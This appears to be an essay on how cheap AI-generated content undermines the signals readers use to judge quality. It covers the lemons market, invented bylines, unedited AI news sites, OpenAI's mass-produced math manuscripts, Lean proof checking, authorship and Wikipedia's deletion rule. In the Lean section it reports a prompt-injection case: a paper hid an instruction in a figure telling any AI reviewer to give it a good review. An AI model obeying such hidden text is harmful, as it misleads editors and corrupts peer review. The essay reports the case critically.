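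A search engine or a streaming service can sort content once for all its users, so they don't each have to do it themselves. But platforms mostly rely on outward signs, such as how much an account uploads and how people respond. These signs can show that a site publishes 300 articles a day, but not which of the articles are false.

Readers could once treat visible effort as some evidence of care. A well-organised ten-page brief suggested that someone had spent days with the filing and would probably have noticed which column was which. A model can now write the same ten pages in a minute, so polish no longer indicates care. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, part of a series about papers that are easy to produce but still laborious to referee, argued that journals should urgently require detailed statements of how authors used AI. Many mathematicians already provide one. Abrishami,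 in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of arXiv mathematics preprints with such an acknowledgement rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. A disclosure explains how a paper came about, but readers still have to find out whether anyone checked it.

### A market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, where a bad car is a "lemon", but the same reasoning applies to briefs.

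Suppose a checked brief costs £70 to produce and is worth £100 to a client. An unchecked one costs £5 and is worth £20, because the client can't safely act on it. Clients can't tell the two apart, so they will pay no more than the average value. If the market has 100 checked briefs and 25 unchecked ones, the average is £84. At that price, a firm makes £14 on each checked brief and £79 on each unchecked one.

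That profit attracts more firms that don't check. When there are 60 unchecked briefs alongside the 100 checked ones, the average value falls to £70 and the careful firms only break even. If more unchecked briefs appear, the careful firms lose money, so they stop checking or close. Clients are then left with briefs worth £20. They would have paid £80 for a checked brief, and careful firms would have accepted that price, but those firms had no way to prove they had checked.

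Akerlof pointed out that guarantees and brand names can prevent this. Suppose a firm promises £2,000 for every error a client reports, and can charge £100 for a brief with that promise. If clients report half of all errors, a firm with errors in 10% of its briefs pays out an average of £100 per brief and loses money. A firm with errors in 1% pays out £10 and makes a £20 profit. Only careful firms can afford the promise, so clients can rely on it.

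The guarantee stops working if clients rarely notice errors. If they report only one in five, the careless firm pays out £40 per brief and keeps £55, so it can offer the same guarantee. A brand name has a similar weakness, because it restrains a firm only if customers find out about its mistakes and the firm can't start again under another name. The EU's labelling rule also relies on names when it exempts reviewed text that somebody has editorial responsibility for.

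### Invented bylines

A publisher can also use a fake byline. In 2023 the news site Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews under the names of people who didn't exist, such as "Drew Ortiz" and "Sora Tanaka". Their portraits came from a website that sold AI-generated headshots. Vincent recounts in *Authenticity In The AI Content Era Will Not Come Cheap* that the magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, deleted the pages after Futurism asked about them.

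Arena said that an outside company, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the reviews and let writers use pen names to protect their privacy. AdVon maintained that people had written the articles. Vincent considered the fake authors a worse problem than the synthetic-sounding prose, since readers expect a review to come from a person who has judged the product. One of them, Drew Ortiz, had a biography that mentioned camping and his parents' farm. Readers who trusted the reviews because of that biography were relying on an invented person, who could not lose a job or reputation over them.

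### News sites without editors

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital rights group that investigated Axon's police reports, has come across a site, News-USA Today, that seems to have no one in charge. In a June 2026 article that Techdirt republished, the EFF's Josh Richman listed five nonexistent EFF experts whom the site had quoted within two months. The EFF tried the contacts on the site and got no answer. The site then published another article that quoted an EFF executive director who didn't exist either.

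The EFF could spot the fakes at once because it knows its own staff. An ordinary reader would have to look up each name, and Richman regretted that the public has to put in so much effort. The complaint evidently didn't give the operator more to lose personally. The EFF couldn't identify the operator, so there was almost no chance of tracing an error to a person, and no penalty would have made much difference.

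NewsGuard, which rates news sources, has been counting sites of this kind. Battelle Media's *Come With Me on a Spin Through the Hellscape* (2023) put NewsGuard's total at about 250 in June 2023. In March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) reported 3,006 sites, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and said the total was growing by 300 to 500 a month. It had also begun using new detection software, so part of the recent growth may be sites it would previously have missed.

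Some of these sites may have an editor. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues say in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* that every site on NewsGuard's list shows strong evidence, such as chatbot error messages left in articles, of publishing without significant human oversight. NewsGuard's announcement gives the same total but omits that criterion. The list could also miss unedited sites with fewer visible errors. NewsGuard sells the data to advertisers, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem but also a reason to avoid listing legitimate customers of the advertising industry by mistake.

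Advertising pays for many of the sites. Automated systems place the adverts regardless of the page's quality, so a false story can earn as much as a true one. In October 2025 a site called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of halftime performer. Coca-Cola isn't a Super Bowl sponsor. According to NewsGuard, the page carried adverts for Expedia, AT&T and several other large companies.

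Suppose an article costs 5p to generate and earns £2 from adverts. A 12-minute check at £50 an hour would cost £10, so the operator would lose money on every article it checked. Advertisers can change this more easily than readers can, by refusing to appear on the sites in NewsGuard's list, which the company offers for that purpose. But some operators don't need the income. NewsGuard has linked 358 of the sites to a pro-Russian influence operation.

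The lemons argument predicts that readers will trust careful news outlets less, but none of these counts measures trust. Testing the prediction would take surveys or experiments in which people judge good articles after seeing many bad ones.

### Ninety thousand songs a day

Music is a more hopeful case. The streaming service Deezer said in October 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that they accounted for only 1–3% of plays. In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of such tracks were fraudulent, meaning that people used software to play them repeatedly and collect the royalties.

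If the same share of streams was fraudulent in 2026, real listeners' plays of AI tracks made up as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams. Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so the low figures don't show that listeners rejected them on merit.

Deezer can do this without judging whether a song is good, because its software only has to detect that a machine made it. Mistakes also do little harm, since a listener who dislikes a track loses a few seconds. A pension fund, by contrast, can't tell that a brief is wrong by reading the first few lines.

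### 722 manuscripts

The strongest evidence against the need for a human curator comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026).

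Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. If each manuscript took a 40-hour week to review, one referee working every week of the year would need about 14 years to review all 722.

OpenAI still did some curating, but no individual author vouched for each manuscript. The company posted results on fewer than one problem in ten, and it said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had taken advice from an independent group of experts and set up a procedure for revising papers.

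The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Fourteen more needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors found within a day.

None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with code that a computer could check. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the proof checker Lean. The withdrawals are only weak evidence that checkable papers are more reliable, because all three trace back to the same mistake.

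### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A proof in Lean breaks the argument into very small steps, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. If a sign is wrong, a later step no longer follows and Lean rejects the proof.

Checking proofs in Lean avoids most of the weaknesses of human review, because Lean doesn't get tired and fluent writing has no effect on it. An AI reviewer, however, reads ordinary text and may follow instructions in it. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The instruction told any AI model to give the paper a "balanced but ultimately good review". The publisher retracted the paper.

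Lean can also find errors that careful people missed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to tens of thousands of pages by many mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company Axiom Math used AI to translate the proof into Lean and found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, but they had gone uncorrected even though the papers had named authors.

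In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument eventually filled more than 500 pages, which is a lot for a referee to check. By 10 November 2026 a computer had verified the proof.

### What it leaves to people

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but somebody still has to make sure that this is the statement people care about. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version of the theorem looks right but allows the numbers to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false, and Lean will never accept a proof of it.

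An error in the other direction is more dangerous. If the code contains an extra condition that no number can meet, the statement becomes trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof that shows nothing of interest. Similarly, a program that compared the Calder brief with last year's column would correctly report a match even though the figure was wrong.

An expert can compare a short statement with the paper in minutes, but some statements are long. The statement of the classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. That is much less to read than the proof, but Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. The best evidence here that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a mistake in one would probably have broken it.

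The code may also prove less than the paper does. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" and looks no further could therefore make an error of commission even though the checker worked correctly.

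OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture has a similar gap. The conjecture is, roughly, that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is also the same as the sphere for the purposes of calculus. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which the Lean check doesn't cover.

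Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. Few outsiders could have checked the proof without the company's help.

Lean also can't check who first had an idea. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten earlier results. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. Steven Miller, whose 2016 argument was central to a result about packing balls in many dimensions, accused the company of research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work in the paper, and he blamed the publicity around it. OpenAI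 later corrected its press release, which had said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

Lean also cannot identify which results matter. It accepts a routine lemma as readily as the solution to a famous problem, and no mathematician can read all 722 manuscripts to find the important ones. Leech and colleagues found that 90 of the solved problems were on a list of the 500 most important open problems, but AI models had selected the problems for that list.

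The curator's job may therefore move from individual proofs to plans and definitions. In Tau Ceti, a library of mathematics in Lean, AI systems already write all the code, while people direct and review the roadmaps that determine what it should contain.

### Who signs

OpenAI's mathematics papers carry the company's name, and its May 2026 paper on the unit distance problem, a question about points in the plane, listed only "OpenAI" as the author. The Computational Complexity blog post *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) compares this with the Higgs boson paper, which named a collaboration as its author but listed nearly 3,000 people at the end. When Anthropic announced a different proof of the same result, a reader commented under the blog post that "Claude" was now an author too.

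Most publishers don't allow the second approach. They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which says AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, agrees and argues that scientists who use such tools must oversee them, disclose what they did, and answer questions about the research afterwards.

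Some publishers don't accept a company as an author either. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computer science research, which require every author to be an identifiable human being. OpenAI would have to name people to publish there.

OpenAI named no human authors for the AI-generated proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, saying that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof came about. But it also said of the proofs that "we take responsibility for their correctness". The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 4,400 signatories, states that both credit and responsibility belong to humans. One of its authors, quoted by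 Silicon Reckoner, called OpenAI's position clever and "extremely political" because the company's staff take all the responsibility and none of the credit.

A reader who finds an error is much better off if a company answers for the paper than if nobody does. OpenAI has money and a reputation to protect, and it withdrew the three faulty manuscripts within a day. But its promise is less demanding than an author's signature, because a wrong paper may not affect the career of anyone who worked on it.

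Readers can see from "Claude" on the author line what produced the proof, but a model can't lose a job or a bonus. Here readers can complain to Anthropic, which published the result, so in practice the two companies' papers differ less than their author lines suggest. The difference would matter more if a stranger put a paper online with Claude as its only author. Anthropic would have no reason to answer for its content, and nobody else would have promised to.

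Papers could avoid the conflict by stating separately what produced the result and who answers for it. One reader of Silicon Reckoner proposed something close to this, with AI as a co-author and a human author responsible for everything. Another reader objected that credit should go to whoever takes the blame. A practical argument for that is that people have less reason to accept responsibility for a paper that does nothing for their reputation.

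### How Wikipedia deletes unreviewed text

Wikipedia has no editor-in-chief, and most of its contributors use pseudonyms. Its volunteers normally discuss a doubtful article for about a week before deciding whether to delete it. In August 2025, the English-language edition adopted a rule that lets administrators immediately delete AI-generated articles that no person reviewed.

The rule doesn't require anyone to guess from the style whether an AI wrote the text. It applies when an article contains signs that any reasonable human review would have removed:

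- text addressed to the person using the chatbot, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article";
- references that don't exist, such as books with invalid ISBNs or links that never worked;
- references that make no sense, such as an identifier that leads to a paper on an unrelated subject, or a source published before the event it supposedly describes.

Volunteers can check most of these quickly. The last digit of an ISBN, for instance, depends on the others, so only about one in ten random numbers would be valid. If ten people spent ten minutes each on an ordinary deletion discussion, one bad article would take 100 minutes of their time. Under the rule, one volunteer can report the article and one administrator can delete it in a total of perhaps five minutes. The time saved matters because AI can produce articles much faster than volunteers can discuss them. Software maintainers have the same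 problem with pull requests.

The rule covers only obvious cases. If someone removes the chatbot's greeting and the dead links but leaves in a false summary of a real book, the article then needs a proper discussion. Someone who checked the references may not have checked the claims.

Wikipedia divides responsibility among thousands of volunteers, which could make them careless, but it reduces that risk by making their work visible. It keeps a public record of every change and the account that made it, and anyone can undo a change. Its policy also puts the burden of proof on whoever adds disputed material, so a volunteer who removes an unsupported claim doesn't have to prove it false. These safeguards work best on pages that people watch, so an error that may last minutes on a famous politician's page could remain for years on a small ferry company's.

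### Which content has a substitute

In each of these cases, a substitute for the curator works when someone other than the publisher can easily detect errors. The table compares several kinds of content.

| Content | Possible substitute | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | Proof checker | Wrong statement, missing credit, significance |
| Software | Automatic tests | Faults that no test covers |
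| Encyclopaedia articles | Volunteers with access to public sources | Errors on pages that few people watch |
| Music | Detection software and listeners' choices | AI tracks that the software doesn't recognise |
| News reports | The people quoted or described | Invented people and events that nobody recognises |
| Private advice | Usually none before the client acts | Almost anything |

Someone also needs a reason to use the substitute. Deezer wants to keep its customers and protect royalties, and mathematicians want to know whether a theorem is true before they build on it. News-USA Today's readers could have looked up its experts, but few people would do that for an article they came across by chance.

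Content needs a check before release if a mistake could cause serious harm before anyone corrects it, even if many people would eventually notice the mistake. If someone finds an error in a proof after a day, mathematicians lose some time and the author can withdraw the proof. But if a medical message tells a patient with a blood clot to wait, a correction the next day may be too late.

If Ruth's firm stopped reviewing briefs, a program could still catch the wrong revenue figure in the ferry brief, but not the missing loan. Each pension fund would have to find the loan in the filing for itself, or learn about it in the spring if Calder failed to repay.
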